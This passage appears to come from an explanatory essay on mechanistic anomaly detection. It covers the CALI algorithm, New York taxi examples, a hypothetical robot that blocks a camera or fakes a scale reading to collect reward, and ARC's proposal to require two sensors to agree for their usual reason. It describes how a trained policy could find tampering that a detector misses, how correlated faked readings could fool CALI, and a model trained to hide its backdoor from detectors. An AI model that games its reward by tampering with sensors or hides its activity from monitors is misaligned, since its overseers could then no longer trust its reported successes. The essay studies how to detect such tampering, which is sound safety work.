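The scale is essential because, if nothing else depended on the block's position, a false report and an unusual movement would look identical. Suhr and colleagues show that even unlimited data could not distinguish them.

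Their algorithm, CALI, needs a causal diagram, which a person can supply or another program can learn. It first estimates the normal relationships with a method that a few odd records can't distort much. It then starts with every value labelled clean and tries relabelling the least likely ones as measurement or mechanistic anomalies. It keeps a new label only if the label makes the data more probable by enough to outweigh the penalty for assuming another rare failure, and it stops when no further label helps.

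CALI placed 90% of the true causes among its top candidates when it had the correct diagram and was tested on data from a physical test device with medium-strength disturbances. It did worse with a learned diagram, and every method did badly on another real dataset with weaker disturbances.

The researchers also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record showed 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, which is more than three times the speed of sound. The fare was $2.50 and the pick-up and drop-off points were almost the same, so CALI identified the recorded distance as the source of the anomaly. Another trip cost $52 for 1.8 miles. Its total agreed with its fare, so CALI attributed the anomaly to a change in how the fare was set. This was correct, because the trip fell under the flat rate for Kennedy airport.

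An agent could exploit CALI's preference for explanations with few failures. If the robot faked both the camera's report and the weight on the scale, CALI would compare two false readings with one unusual movement of the block. Because it treats failures as independent, it would tend to favor the single movement and accept that the block had arrived. Independence is a much better assumption for broken equipment than for an agent with a reason to corrupt both sensors together.

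### What to do with a flag

A designer could simply withhold payment:

reward = camera's report × (1 if not flagged, 0 if flagged)

Suppose the detector flags 90% of attempts with a blocked camera and 5% of real successes. Pushing works 80% of the time, so its average reward is now 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The average reward for blocking the camera is 0.1, so even this imperfect detector makes pushing the better policy.

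But the 90% is an average over the ways of blocking the camera that the detector has encountered. If the robot finds one that the detector misses more than 76% of the time, blocking the camera that way will again have the higher expected reward, and training will reinforce it. The tampering detector in the apple-collecting experiment failed in this way. The 2023 benchmarks used fixed data, so they could not test whether their detectors would avoid this failure.

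Training can also change a network's internal activity. The model trained to hide its backdoor still behaved exactly as its trainers wanted, but one earlier detector scored only 0.66 on it. Those trainers penalised detectable activity directly. A reward that drops to 0 after a flag puts less pressure on the model, but it also favours activity that the detector misses. The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to train models against such flags. Its researchers think a robust detector would have to follow the whole training process and record each new structure as it forms, because the workings of a finished network could be too well hidden for anyone to recover.

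Sending flagged cases to a reviewer is slower, but it means that real successes flagged by mistake can still be rewarded. If 100 of 10,000 reported successes are fake, the detector above flags 90 of them along with 495 real ones, so the reviewer examines 585 attempts instead of 10,000. Keenan and colleagues suggest a similar division between detectors, in which one that uses few resources screens everything and their own, which uses more, checks what the first one flags.

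### A new method is abnormal too

Some philosophers appeal to "the normal way", and Keil objected that no causal route is deviant by nature. That objection is much weaker here because the designer decides what counts as normal when she chooses the trusted examples. But her examples can't include good methods that nobody has used yet. The flat airport fare was anomalous but legitimate. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever defence against the first thief may look as abnormal as a fake picture.

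A commenter called Vaniver pointed out that a new drug can't cure a cancer patient for the normal reason if nobody has ever recovered from that cancer. Christiano (2022) replied, in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not stay healthy for that reason. On this view, the test should cover only the last step, from the state of the world to the sensors.

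To find where that part begins, the Alignment Research Center proposes using at least two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that explains both readings, whether the thief stayed at home or was stopped by a brilliant new defence. If the thief fakes both readings, they agree because of the tampering. The designer can therefore require that the sensors agree because of their usual common cause, which is that the diamond is safe. The Center thinks this is plausible for simple kinds of explanation but has not worked out the details.

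This is the best available reply, and it would catch the blocked camera even if the robot also made the scale give a false reading. But it misses the fluke, because once the falling box has shoved the block onto the square, the block's presence explains the camera and scale readings in the usual way. To flag that run, the test would also have to cover the earlier part of the route, from the arm to the block, and then it would flag the first use of any good new technique too. Rerunning the attempt with the target somewhere else would help the reviewer, because a robot with a real technique can move the block to the new spot.

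### Errors that have become normal

Another of Christiano's examples, from mathematics, closely resembles the cancelling errors. The determinant of a square grid with the numbers a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row is ad − bc. If the bottom row is all zeros, the determinant is 0 whatever the top row contains. With 2 and 3 above 4 and 6, it is 0 only because 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 happen to be equal. We can tell these cases apart by replacing the non-zero numbers with new random ones and recalculating. If the original zero was a coincidence, the new determinant will almost never be 0. Christiano knew of no case where an efficient test could not tell two clearly distinct mechanisms apart, and he asked readers for counterexamples.

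The robot's errors are harder to flag because the same faulty calculation lies behind all its successes. If the designer fills the trusted set with those successes, the faulty calculation becomes the normal explanation, and a correct one would count as an anomaly. Functional attribution tolerates a few bad examples, and in one test its performance declined only gradually as their share rose to 5%, but in the robot's trusted set the share would be 100%.

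The function that doubles its first number is a similar case, from the task on which the 2023 detectors added nothing. Both would fail on other numbers, such as 1 + 2 or a square 80 centimetres away. The designer therefore has to check the method behind each trusted example, or vary the task widely, before using the examples to define what is normal.
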